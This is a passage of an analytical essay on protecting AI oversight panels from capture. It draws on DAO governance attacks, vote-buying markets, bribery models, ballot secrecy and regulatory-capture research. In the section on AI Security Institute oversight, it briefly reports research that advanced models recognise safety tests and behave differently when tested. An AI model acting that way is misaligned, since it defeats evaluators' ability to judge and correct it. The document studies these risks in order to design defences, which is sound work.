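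Ten cases are too few to measure how well vetoes work. Indexed Finance also doesn't fit the pattern. Six days after the first attempt, a different account bought enough tokens to win. Supporters had already submitted a proposal that would have locked everyone out of the funds forever, and it was due to take effect first. Neither side wanted that, so they negotiated, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The DAO gave control of the funds to a group of former contributors only after that.

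At Term, the alarm would have been easy to trigger. Sentora points out that anyone can see an account move from a negligible share of the votes to a controlling one, even before it proposes anything. But an alert for "one account holds a majority" would have been on before the attacker arrived, because a single account already held all the votes in the main vault, and people tend to ignore an alarm that is always on. Depositors had also ignored the DAO's five earlier proposals, which received no votes. The vault's largest depositor converted 2,837 shares into voting tokens, more than enough to outvote the attacker, but only did so over an hour after the money had gone. Nexus Mutual reports that late opposition by depositors saved two other vaults.

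Attackers sometimes check whether anyone is watching before they act. Before attacking Synthetify in October 2023, the attacker submitted more than 20 pointless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them, so the attacker hid the theft in another one. An auditor could run the same test by occasionally submitting a harmless but obviously improper proposal and recording how long it takes anyone to object.

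The attack on Neutron led to the most drastic response. After the theft, Neutron stopped, which trapped an estimated $5 million. The operators of the Cosmos Hub, a connected network, then halted the Hub for almost 25 hours, although the attacker had not exploited a flaw in it. During the halt, they moved the attacker's tokens on the Hub to an account that several of the operating companies jointly controlled. Toon puts the amount at 1.2 million tokens, while White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, puts it at about 1.73 million.

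The halts kept roughly four-fifths of the money from the attacker, who still took about $1.8 million, or 89 times the cost of the votes. To make the attack unprofitable, the halts would have had to save 99.8% of the money. The halts also showed that a group of companies could stop everyone's transactions and move tokens without the owner's consent. That power was useful against a thief, but anyone who gained control of the group would have it too.

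### The same attacks on an appointed panel

On the example panel, buying tokens corresponds to winning appointments, because a company cannot buy votes on an exchange but can try to influence who appoints the members. A flash loan corresponds to an acting appointment or a proxy, which provides a vote for a single meeting. A late vote corresponds to an item the chair adds to the agenda at the last minute, when opponents have left or never planned to come.

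Suppose four members are on leave, their seats count as vacant, and the appointing authority names four acting members for one afternoon. Two regular members already favor the company. If four other regular members attend, the meeting has a quorum of ten, and the company wins 6–4 with the acting members' votes. None of the panel's six rules prohibits this, provided that the affiliation limit doesn't exclude the acting members.

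The equivalent of a snapshot is to fix the electorate when the panel announces a proposal:

```
entitled(m, d)  means
    member(m) SINCE[14,∞) (lists(d) AND member(m))
```

The panel puts proposal *d* on its published agenda when it "lists" *d*. Member *m* is entitled to take part in the decision if *m* was already a member at a listing at least 14 days ago and has been one ever since. The quorum rule then becomes:

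```
ALWAYS FORALL d. adopts(d) IMPLIES
    (COUNT m. present(m) AND entitled(m, d)) ≥ 10
```

Whenever the panel adopts *d*, at least ten entitled members are present. The majority and amendment rules need the same change. If the rules only stopped acting members from voting, six allies could still use four newcomers to complete the quorum. Under the new definition, the meeting in the example has only six entitled members, so it cannot make any decisions.

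The definition also prevents members from adding a proposal and adopting it the same day, because nobody is entitled to vote on a proposal until 14 days after it is listed. The text has to stay the same during those two weeks, which the panel can ensure by recording its hash. Proxies don't count unless the panel changes the definition of "present", which requires a member to have arrived in person.

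Two weeks is too long to wait if the panel has to stop a dangerous AI model immediately, so it needs a faster procedure. But Beanstalk and Neutron show that such procedures attract attackers. The panel could limit urgent decisions to pausing a launch, and let each pause expire after 14 days unless an ordinary vote confirms it. A company might still use this to delay a competitor's launch for two weeks, but that is a smaller risk than letting a hastily assembled majority approve a launch that nobody can undo.

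Term's participation rule was weak because it counted only people who had signed up to vote. The example panel's quorum and the EU panel's threshold for formal warnings avoid this weakness because neither shrinks when people lose interest. But it also means an inattentive panel cannot act.

Opponents of the Compound proposal lost partly because they had to turn out for three votes, while the attackers had to win only one. A panel could bar anyone from resubmitting a rejected proposal for six months unless there is new evidence. Software can enforce the six-month wait, but a person has to judge whether the evidence is new and whether a reworded proposal is really different.

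Long-term appointments are a greater threat than acting ones, and a 14-day rule does little against them. Staggering the members' terms is the closest equivalent of a spending limit. If five of the 15 seats become vacant each year, an appointing authority that starts with no allies needs two years to fill the six seats that can win a vote at bare quorum, and three to fill the 12 that can change the rules. By contrast, the terms of all 40 members of the UN panel end on the same day in February 2029, so a single round of appointments could replace the entire panel. Staggering works only if nobody can dismiss members early, and it also slows the repair of a panel that has already been captured.

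A veto is harder to transfer. An outside authority, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, could cancel a captured panel's decision to approve a launch. But if it could also cancel objections to a launch, a company could capture that authority alone and ignore the 15 members. It would be safer to let the authority cancel only approvals, although this would again delay some harmless models.

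### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a token market, an appointing authority can investigate candidates and refuse them, and each appointee has only one vote. The prices that attackers paid to capture DAOs therefore cannot be used to estimate the cost of capturing an AI oversight panel.

The profit condition also changes, because a company with friends on a panel has nothing to resell and so no resale loss to deter it. But it has more to lose if someone finds out, because it has a name, customers and a license to operate. Sentora notes a similar contrast with company takeovers, where a new owner has legal duties to the other shareholders and faces disclosure rules and lawsuits.

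A delay protects a DAO's depositors by giving them time to withdraw. Members of the public cannot escape the effects of an AI model that a panel has wrongly approved, so a delay helps them only if a court, a regulator or the panel itself can still reverse the decision.

Appointments also leave less evidence than token purchases. On a blockchain, anyone can see 29 accounts accumulating tokens, even if nobody knows who owns them. A company that recommends a candidate to a minister in conversation may leave no record. A company that knows who sits on the panel may also find it easier to pay those members than to influence appointments, just as someone can pay a DAO's voters without buying their tokens.

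## Bribery and the choice between public and secret ballots

Someone who bribes a voter controls the vote, but the voter keeps the token or seat. If ten members of the example panel meet and a company has paid six of them to approve a launch, the monitor counts ten members present, six supporters and no new employers, so every rule holds. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about DAOs, where measures of token ownership miss bribery because bribed voters still own their tokens.

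### Open markets for votes

Some DAO members sell their votes openly. At Paladin Lending, which Feichtinger and colleagues studied, token holders put their tokens into a pool, and a buyer pays a fee to use the votes for a limited time. A program holds the tokens during the loan, so the buyer can vote with them but cannot sell them. The buyer needs no collateral and loses nothing if the token's price falls. The blockchain records every loan. In 2024, the pools alone were too small for anyone to use them to take over a DAO.

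LobbyFi sells votes on one proposal at a time. Token holders assign their votes to LobbyFi in return for income and can take them back at any time. According to Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, the LobbyFi team decides which votes to sell, then sets a price or holds an auction between the two sides. If a proposal has a clear beneficiary, the price is generally 1% of the expected gain.

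In spring 2025, a buyer paid LobbyFi 5 ether, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in the Arbitrum DAO, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid around 0.15% of their value. The buyer cast the votes for Joseph Schiarizzi, a candidate for the DAO's oversight and transparency committee. The seat paid about 66 ether a year, including possible bonuses, or 13 times the price of the votes. Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky".

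LobbyFi replied that it discloses its prices and gives others time to react. Members of the DAO discussed disqualifying bought votes, penalizing violations or leaving the market alone, but had not decided when CryptoSlate published its report. A monitor could exclude votes cast from LobbyFi's known accounts, but sellers could then make private deals.

In a later election, the governance security company blockful bought LobbyFi's votes to support its own candidacy for Arbitrum's security council. Blockful's *Governance Security* explains that the company wanted to demonstrate the risk and would resign if it won. A forum member put the price at 1.4 ether. Other voters had held votes in reserve and used them to push blockful out of the winning places. When someone on the forum asked which rule blockful had broken, nobody named one. The defense worked because blockful had announced the purchase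 and its opponents still had votes to cast.

These markets are too small to control Arbitrum's most important decisions. Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to pass a harmful proposal against opposition, while vote sellers and token lenders together could supply about 75 million. But blockful estimates that only about 30 million votes would guarantee a seat on the security council.

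Buying votes can also serve a defensible cause. In 2022 Tribe DAO voted to compensate the victims of an $80 million theft, then narrowly reversed its decision. Two victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had lost about $21 million between them. They publicly offered Tribe's voters around ten cents per token, over $9 million in total, to support repayment, and the DAO approved it that September. Their claim was strong, but the same offer could have won the vote for someone with no claim.

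### Hidden markets

In a 2018 blog post, Daian and colleagues introduced the term "Dark DAO" for a group that uses software to buy votes secretly. Austgen and colleagues built working prototypes in 2023. The seller lets a program control the digital key that signs their votes, but only for the vote they have sold. The program pays the seller only if it can cast that vote as the buyer ordered, so the buyer and seller don't need to trust each other. Allen and colleagues explain that the hardware it runs on can conceal a program, its inputs and its results.

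A vote bribed through a Dark DAO looks like any other on the blockchain, because it has a valid signature and comes from an account that held its tokens at the snapshot. Observers cannot tell who sold their votes or even how many people did. Several accounts voting the same way proves little, because people who agree also vote alike. A Dark DAO could do damage even without changing a result, since suspicion alone that one exists may make people doubt an election.

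Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO in 2024, and Colebrander and Nave found no sign of one at Arbitrum. This is weak evidence that none are in use, because a Dark DAO is designed to leave no signs. A better reason to doubt their use is that bribers rarely need them, because a few large holders decide the result in most DAOs and a briber can approach them directly. Austgen and colleagues expect the threat to grow if DAOs spread their votes among more people. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) still describes confidential vote buying only as possible in principle.

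The main technical countermeasure is to make voters prove they have had full access to their own key. Someone whose key exists only inside the concealing hardware cannot do this. A DAO's software could require the proof before accepting a vote, so it is one of the few protections against bribery that a program can enforce. The requirement doesn't stop people who control their own keys from voting as a briber asks and using the public record to show that they did.

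### Winning a vote for $90

An appointed panel has no token market, but a briber may be able to buy its votes even more cheaply. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) proved that an outsider can control a committee at almost no cost by rewarding decisive votes differently from others. An earlier version (Dal Bó, 2004) illustrates this with three neighbors who vote on selling a green area to a developer. The same method works on the example panel.

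Suppose all 15 members attend and all oppose a launch, which needs eight votes. Each would give up $100,000 to prevent it. The company promises each member $10 for voting yes, plus another $100,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive, meaning that exactly eight members vote yes. Each member then faces three possibilities:

| Other members who vote yes | Effect of this member's vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
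|---|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | None, the launch fails | $0 | +$10 |
| Exactly seven | It decides the launch | $0 | −$100,000 + $100,010 = +$10 |
| Eight or more | None, the launch passes | −$100,000 | −$100,000 + $10 = −$99,990 |

Each member is $10 better off voting yes in every row, whatever the others do. So all 15 vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the company pays $150 for a launch that the members would together have given up $1.5 million to prevent.

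The company could save money by making the offer to only nine members. The launch would then pass 9–6 for $90, and still no single vote would be decisive. The split would look like ordinary disagreement to anyone reading the minutes.

The panel's 12-vote rule for amendments gives almost no extra protection, because the company could make the same offer to 13 members for $130. Adding seats doesn't help either. Only unanimity defeats the scheme, because every yes vote is then decisive and the company would owe all 15 members the large payment. But unanimity would let a single member block any launch.

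The result depends on several assumptions:

- The company can see how each member voted.
- The members believe its promises. If exactly eight voted yes, it would owe them $800,080.
- The members care about the money and the launch, but not about how they themselves vote.
- The members cannot make binding agreements with each other. Merely agreeing to vote no isn't enough, because each of them still gains $10 by breaking the agreement.
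- Nobody is making competing offers.

The third assumption is the least realistic for a panel of experts. Suppose a member would need $50,000 to make up for the damage to their reputation and conscience from voting for a harmful launch, whatever the result. By the same reasoning, the company would have to compensate nine members, which raises the total bribe from $90 to about $450,000. A member who refuses bribes on principle would not accept any amount in this range.

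In a DAO, two of the other assumptions are easy to meet. The blockchain shows every vote, and a program can hold the bribe and pay it out automatically, so voters don't have to trust the briber to pay. Dal Bó suggests that the result may explain why some interest groups gain far more from politicians than they spend on influencing them, though there are other possible explanations.

Dal Bó also proposes a defense in which the members vote secretly, after the company has made its offers, on whether to require unanimity for this decision. Members who expect the cheap scheme to succeed would support the change, because it lets each of them stop the launch. But if the change itself needs all 15 votes, the company can prevent it by fully compensating one member, for about $100,000. If any one member can trigger the change, the company has to compensate everyone, but then each member has a veto.

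### What a secret ballot changes

A public ballot lets citizens see which members keep siding with a company, but also lets the company check that the members it bribed voted as promised. A secret ballot prevents both. If the company bribing the example panel could see only the result, it could no longer single out decisive votes. By Dal Bó's calculation, it would have to promise to pay eight members slightly over $100,000 each if the launch passed, or about $800,000 in total.

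Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless members face strong and well-informed pressure over their individual votes. In his model, if a secret ballot produces a harmful decision, the public replaces the whole panel because it cannot tell who was responsible. Members therefore risk their seats under both kinds of ballot, and a public ballot never makes bribery more expensive than a secret one. The advantage of a public ballot is that the public can remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones.

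Whether secrecy helps also depends on who is applying the pressure. In 2004, Dal Bó noted that the European Central Bank kept its votes secret, while the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve published theirs. He considered this consistent with the model, because the European board members represented countries that might press them to favor national interests. A member of the UN's AI panel could face similar pressure from a government that wants to protect a domestic AI company.

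DAOs have a related problem with representatives, who vote on behalf of token holders. Feichtinger and colleagues note that representatives may be cheap to bribe, because they do not own the tokens they vote with and lose little if the price falls. In *Kite*, Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues (2025) present a system that hides which representative a token holder has chosen but can leave the representatives' own votes public. They warn that secret votes would make representatives harder to hold to account. The best argument for publishing the votes of oversight panel members is that they also decide on behalf of other people.

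### Ballots without receipts

Hiding votes from outsiders does not by itself stop bribery, because a bribed member may want to reveal theirs. A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone afterwards how they voted. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receipt-freeness from ballot secrecy, which only keeps observers from finding out how someone voted, and from coercion resistance, which also protects voters whom a briber instructs before the vote.

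An electronic system can keep votes secret but still let voters prove how they voted, in which case it is not receipt-free. A voter's computer typically encrypts the vote with a random number. A voter who saves that number can give it to a briber, who repeats the encryption and checks whether the result matches the ballot on record. BBB-Voting, a blockchain system described in *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025), has perfect ballot secrecy but is not receipt-free. Kite also doesn't prevent voters from proving which representative they chose.

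In a polling booth, the voter marks a paper ballot alone, drops it in a box and takes nothing away, so they cannot later prove how they voted. Electronic systems imitate this in two main ways. A server can encrypt each ballot again with a number the voter never sees, so the number the voter saved from the first encryption no longer proves their vote. Or voters can secretly replace their votes until the deadline, so proof of an earlier vote does not show which vote was counted.

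Voters still have to trust whoever runs the system. In Kite, a committee decrypts the totals. Its members can each hold part of the key, but enough of them acting together could also decrypt individual secret votes. Cryptographic proofs can show that the committee counted correctly, but not that its members kept the votes secret.

A panel of 15 can avoid most of this by voting on paper behind a screen, without phones, since a member could use a photograph of the ballot to prove how they voted. Two members from opposing sides can count the votes. Members who vote from home are harder to protect, because a briber could watch them vote.

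A secret ballot also takes information away from the monitor. The example panel's formulas for majorities and amendments check who voted for each proposal, but a secret ballot records only the total, so the monitor has to rely on whoever counted the votes. Sending members a confirmation of their recorded votes would catch errors like those on Tally's website, but it would give members a receipt to show a briber. Secrecy would also prevent auditors from comparing how members with and without ties to a company vote.

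### Choices between public and secret

An oversight body can publish some information about its votes and withhold the rest:

| What the panel publishes | What the public can judge | What a briber can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Named votes immediately | Each member's choices | Each vote |
| Named votes after a delay | Each member's choices, but late | Each vote, but late |
| The result and reasons | The quality of the argument | The result, and perhaps who wrote the reasons |
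| The result and totals | How divided the panel was | How many members voted yes |

Delayed publication protects members from pressure while they decide. Many DAOs use a short delay, in which the voting platform Snapshot hides votes until voting ends. This keeps members from following influential voters, but a briber only has to wait a few days before paying. A delay of several years is a better defense, because the member has to trust the briber to pay long after the vote. However, a program could hold the money until then. The appointing authority might also have reappointed the member by the time the votes came out, without seeing them.

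Publishing reasons while keeping the votes secret lets outside experts test the panel's argument against the evidence, so it suits decisions that depend on technical questions. Members who disagree can also publish an unsigned dissent to warn the public about a weak decision without exposing themselves. But a captured majority can write plausible reasons, and nobody outside the panel can tell which members to replace. On a small panel, colleagues may also recognize who wrote what.

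Publishing only totals shows how close a decision was and lets outsiders check that the announced numbers meet the required majority. In DAOs, where voters hold different numbers of tokens, exact totals can also reveal individual votes. If only one voter holds a fractional number of tokens, that voter must have chosen the option whose total includes a fraction. Breckenridge and colleagues tested such inferences on 3,844 past proposals. Using only the totals and each voter's token count, they identified at least one vote in 81% of the proposals and every vote in 29%.

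Even when members of an appointed panel have equal votes, a total of 15–0 reveals how everyone voted. Totals also help a briber monitor a group. If a company bribes eight members to vote yes and the total shows only three yes votes, at least five have broken the deal, although the company cannot tell which ones.

Breckenridge and colleagues also simulated how much secrecy raises the price of bribery. In 3,582 DAO votes, publishing only the winner made bribery 2.9 times as expensive on average as publishing every vote. Publishing the winner with slightly blurred totals made it at least 1.5 times as expensive. In votes where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, the figures rose to 14.2 and 4.1. The simulation inferred voters' preferences from their past votes and assumed voters had no receipts, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact numbers.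 If all 15 members of the example panel vote, changing the result takes five or more switches only when the margin is 12–3 or wider. Secrecy may therefore help least in close votes, where a briber needs to bribe the fewest people.

For the example panel, a reasonable compromise is to publish reasons and vote totals within 14 days, and named votes once the members' terms have ended. The public would eventually learn how each member voted, and a company that bribed a member would have to wait years to confirm how that member voted. If journalists and other experts follow the panel closely, publishing named votes immediately may be better, because members then have more to lose from a vote they cannot defend.

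### Where the law has to take over

No form of ballot stops a company from making an offer, so the rest of the protection has to come from the law. In Dal Bó's scheme the company pays only $90, which leaves investigators almost no money to trace. The law therefore has to punish the promise of a bribe as well as the payment. Laws against bribing public officials commonly do this, but members of a company's own safety committee may not count as public officials. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* suggests that vote buying may well be legal in DAOs. A body that cannot rely on criminal law should at least write a ban on selling votes into its members' contracts, so that any member who sells a vote has clearly broken a rule.

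Unlike monitors, investigators can search messages, question witnesses under oath and offer leniency to the first person who confesses. A small panel helps them because the company has to approach nine identifiable people, any one of whom could report it. A Dark DAO could instead deal with thousands of anonymous sellers who have never met the buyer.

To preserve evidence, the panel could seal the named votes and divide the key among, for example, a court and two independent institutions, which would open the votes only for a criminal investigation. Investigators could then compare the votes with messages and bank records. But a briber would also value the sealed file and could try to corrupt the people holding the key.

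## Capture that breaks no rule

Suppose a minister appoints all 15 members of the example panel by the proper procedure. None of them works for an AI company, holds its shares or takes its money. They meet with a full quorum and publish their votes and reasons on time. But they get all their technical information from AI companies, several hope to work for one some day, and they review only the models that the chair puts on the agenda. The monitor reports no violation because the panel has followed all the rules.

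An oversight body can be captured through what its members know and want. Because this takes no bribe or false declaration, it is the easiest form of capture to deny and the hardest to prove.

### What it takes to prove capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, typically to keep out new competitors. He later added that a regulation's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects."

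Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this inference. Almost any regulation leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for a winner will find one. They reserve the word "capture" for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove it, a researcher has to show:

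- what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong
- that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's
- that the industry acted to bring this about, and effectively enough to explain a good part of the shift

Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American candidate is the board that once decided which airlines could enter the market, and they have doubts even about that. They accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, but they think unfounded claims of capture are far more common.

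The public interest in AI is hard to define. When Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts what the regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the answers included 14 goals, among them preventing harm, innovation and legal certainty. A panel that approves launches quickly may serve innovation at the expense of preventing harm. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the definition of the public interest from laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. For an oversight panel, the equivalent would be its founding document.

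Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regulator, and weak if the regulator still does more good than harm. They expect weak capture to be common. A weakly captured panel needs repair, and abolishing it could be what the industry wants.

Under their definition, a panel whose members share a company's views isn't captured if the company did nothing to bring this about. But such a panel may protect the public no better than a captured one.

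### Five kinds of dependence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with US experts from government, research and civil society. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, control of information in 9, and the social or intellectual status of industry figures in 7.

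Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. The counts reflect the concerns of a small group of outsiders almost three years ago and do not measure how often each method worked. They are still a useful guide to how panel members can become dependent.

**Appointments.** A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. On the EU panel, that is the European Commission, whose AI Office receives the panel's warnings. None of the experts thought AI companies were trying to gain influence by restructuring regulatory institutions. The best evidence on appointments comes from company boards.

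**Information.** AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, and interviewees said the companies withheld important facts. OpenAI, for example, chose to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture, because officials who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it.

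*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of this theory, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. The study analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. The study therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

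This is good evidence against a flood of citations, but it doesn't rule out influence through other channels. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues also removed reports that commenters had attached, so a company that attached its evidence instead of citing it would appear to have supplied little evidence. Much of the contact also happens outside the comment process. One of Wei's interviewees reported that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with the industry.

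**Future jobs.** A company can influence a member without promising anything if everyone knows that companies hire former overseers. One interviewee expected demand to be highest for the officials who write the first AI rules, because they know the subject and the people. Other interviewees didn't think the problem was serious yet. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has already moved from Anthropic's trust to Anthropic. Carpenter and Moss describe a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favored industry and, just over a year later, joined a company the commission regulated. They find capture plausible in that case but unproven.

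**Shared outlook.** Companies can gain influence without changing anyone's mind by helping people who already agree with them, for instance by endowing their professorships or inviting them onto advisory boards. Some interviewees also thought that officials deferred to technology executives because of the executives' status. *AI Policy for Whom?*, by Ericson, Carli and colleagues, argues that the EU's AI Act itself puts growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare. If so, a panel that applied the law faithfully could still favor companies.

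Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of such influence in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the AI Act and three global AI summits. Using a list of 27 patterns of capture, they found 249 instances. Among the most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". The count shows that these arguments were widespread in coverage of the events, but not that they changed a decision. A person can also come to believe, correctly, that a particular rule stifles innovation without any help from a company.

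**Agenda and budget.** The example panel's rules don't specify which models it must review. If companies launch 20 models a year and the panel has the staff to review six, whoever picks the six may have more influence than any voting member. Companies can also steer a discussion toward technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

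Governments can also lawfully redirect an overseer. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, exists by ministerial decision and has no statutory basis. Its mandate shifted twice in 15 months and came to exclude bias and discrimination, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). This shows how someone can change what a body oversees without changing who sits on it or how it votes, though it isn't evidence that companies captured the institute.

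Part of the agenda can also move to another body. The EU relies on the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to turn legal terms such as "human oversight" into technical specifications. Companies that can pay engineers to attend meetings for years have an advantage in these organizations. A program could use a committee's membership list to calculate the share of members who represent companies, but it couldn't tell from the list whose draft the committee started from.

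### When the overseen system shapes the evidence

Rost compared six ways of governing powerful technology. He rated each on six criteria, such as whether anyone can hold the responsible parties to account and whether an outside authority can correct or stop the system. Leaving aside nuclear inspections, which he included only as an analogy, the number of criteria on which each arrangement was strained or failing was:

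| Arrangement | Weak ratings out of six |
|---|---|
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | 1 |
| Software that advises US judges on sentencing | 3 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | 6 |

A court or legislature can solve much of the problem with sentencing software by ordering disclosure, because the main obstacle is a trade secret, but disclosure doesn't solve the problem at the UK institute. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognized safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy, and he reports that models adjust their behavior when they recognize a test. An independent panel with a full quorum and every test result could therefore approve a dangerous model that behaved well only during testing. Even access to the model's internal numbers might not reveal this.

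Voluntary commitments have a different weakness. The company writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, so there is no separate overseer to capture.

Rost was the only rater, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The most capable systems in his sample also had the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot show whether capability or weak institutions caused the poor ratings. The medical device regulator did best even though it handles more complex technology than the courts do, which suggests that legal powers and experience still matter.

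### Independent directors who owe their seats to the boss

Company boards offer better data on dependence, because thousands of them have the same job of supervising a chief executive. In *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014), three economists studied about 1,500 large US companies from 1996 to 2010. They suspected that directors who join a board under a chief executive are less willing to challenge that person, even if they meet the formal definition of independence. Their measure is simple:

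co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% had joined under the current chief executive. The two measures were almost unrelated, so a board's formal independence was a poor predictor of how co-opted it was.

Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. Raising the co-opted share of the board by 0.32 from its average, or about three seats on a board of ten, weakened this link by almost two-thirds. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, but their pay was not tied more closely to performance. The share of formally independent directors explained little of these patterns. Independent directors who arrived before the chief executive were associated with closer supervision, while those who arrived afterwards behaved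 as though they were not independent.

Coles and colleagues obtained similar results after removing the effect of time in office. Success could otherwise explain the pattern, because successful chief executives give boards less reason to dismiss them and stay long enough to appoint more directors. The researchers also used a change in stock exchange rules after 2002, which required a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new ones, which raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's success. The main findings largely held. One weakness is that the study counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, because companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive.

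The exchange rules required more directors who met the formal test and, as a side effect, increased the number who owed their seats to the current chief executive. Co-opted directors have become more common in US companies since 2002, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025).

Co-option isn't always harmful. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that it promotes innovation, apparently because managers worry less about losing their jobs over a risky project. That effect may not be desirable for an AI safety committee.

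An oversight body could calculate co-option from its members' appointment dates. If the example panel replaces five members a year, its co-option will reach 100% three years after a new minister takes office. The figure measures dependence on whoever makes the appointments, so it matters most for a committee inside an AI company, or where a company influences the minister. It isn't useful for a new body. The European Commission appointed all 60 members of the EU panel at once, so the panel's co-option started at 100%.

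### Signs that software can track

In ProMarket, Carpenter complains that society has never agreed on the measurements or red flags that would identify capture. The mechanisms above suggest some candidates:

| Sign | Data needed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One minister or executive appointed most members | Appointment dates | Many terms ended at the same time |
| Members come from AI companies or join them later | Employment histories, including several years after members leave | Few other employers need their skills |
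| A member usually votes for the result a company wants | Named votes and the company's stated position | The company was usually right |
| The panel often overrules its staff in a company's favor | Staff advice, logged before the vote | The staff were too cautious |
| The panel rarely reviews one company's models | A list of launches and the panel's agendas | Those models were low-risk |
| Budget cuts follow decisions against a company | Dates of budgets and decisions | The government cut every budget |

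The comparison with staff advice is probably the most informative, because the staff give a second opinion on the same file. Suppose they advise against ten launches and in favor of ten others. If the panel overrules them on seven of the first ten and none of the second, it should have to explain the difference. But the staff may share the members' dependence, and those who expect to be overruled will soon soften their advice. If the panel then overrules them less often, that could mean capture has spread to the staff.

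Some of these data don't exist yet. A panel would need its members to agree in advance to report the jobs they take after leaving. If the panel withholds named votes until members' terms end, to make bribery harder, outsiders can't calculate voting patterns until then, though an auditor with confidential access could do so earlier.

### How a good test accuses honest people

Suppose an auditor screens 300 oversight panel members, 15 of whom are captured. All 300 have voted on ten launches. Captured members vote for the company's launch 90% of the time. Independent members do so 60% of the time, because most launches are reasonably safe. The auditor flags everyone who voted for at least eight of the ten.

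| | Members | Chance of a flag | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | 15 | 93% | 14 |
| Independent | 285 | 17% | 48 |

The test catches nearly all the captured members, but more than three-quarters of the people it flags are independent. A flag raises the probability that a member is captured from 5% to 23%. This justifies a closer look at the 62 flagged members instead of all 300, but publishing the list would smear the 48 who are independent.

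Longer voting records reduce errors due to chance. With 50 votes per member and a threshold of 40, the auditor would still catch almost every captured member and would expect to flag fewer than one independent member. But this assumes that all independent members are equally inclined to approve launches. Suppose 30 of them are optimists who honestly support 80% of launches. Each optimist has a 58% chance of being flagged, so the auditor would expect to flag about 18 independent members, which is more than the number of captured members. A higher threshold would clear most of the optimists. No threshold can separate a captured member from an honest one who supports 90% of launches, because the record doesn't include the reasons for votes.

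### When members know the measure

A captured member who knows that the threshold is eight out of ten can stay below it and still serve the company. If the company cares about only two of the ten launches, the member can vote for those two and five others, and against the remaining three. The company gets everything it wanted, and the auditor sees only seven votes in its favor. Giving more weight to important launches would help, but the company knows better than the auditor which ones are important.

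The other signs are just as easy to avoid. If former members must report new jobs for two years, a company can wait 25 months to hire one, or arrange a position at a law firm it uses. An executive can win over directors who were already on the board without changing measured co-option. A measure can also lose its value even if nobody cheats. Under the stock exchange rules, companies could meet the new standard with any director who fitted the definition.

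Companies can also use the warning signs of capture to discredit an honest panel. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* describes industry interests that complain of capture to oppose regulation, and Wei and colleagues doubt that some corporate accusations of capture are sincere. A company that loses a vote could point out that the members who opposed it used to work for consumer groups or nearly always vote together.

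To limit both problems, the panel could choose its measures before any contested decision and apply them to every interest, including governments and campaign groups. The auditor could also examine a few unflagged members at random each year. Members who stay below every threshold would then still risk being examined, and the results would show how many captured members the flags miss.

### Courts, lotteries and separate budgets

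A court can consider questions that no formula settles, such as whether six members whose institutes depend on one company's money are "independent of industry". It can also compel testimony, which might produce the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require. But courts are slow, they act only when someone with the right to sue does so, and judges also rely on experts to explain AI.

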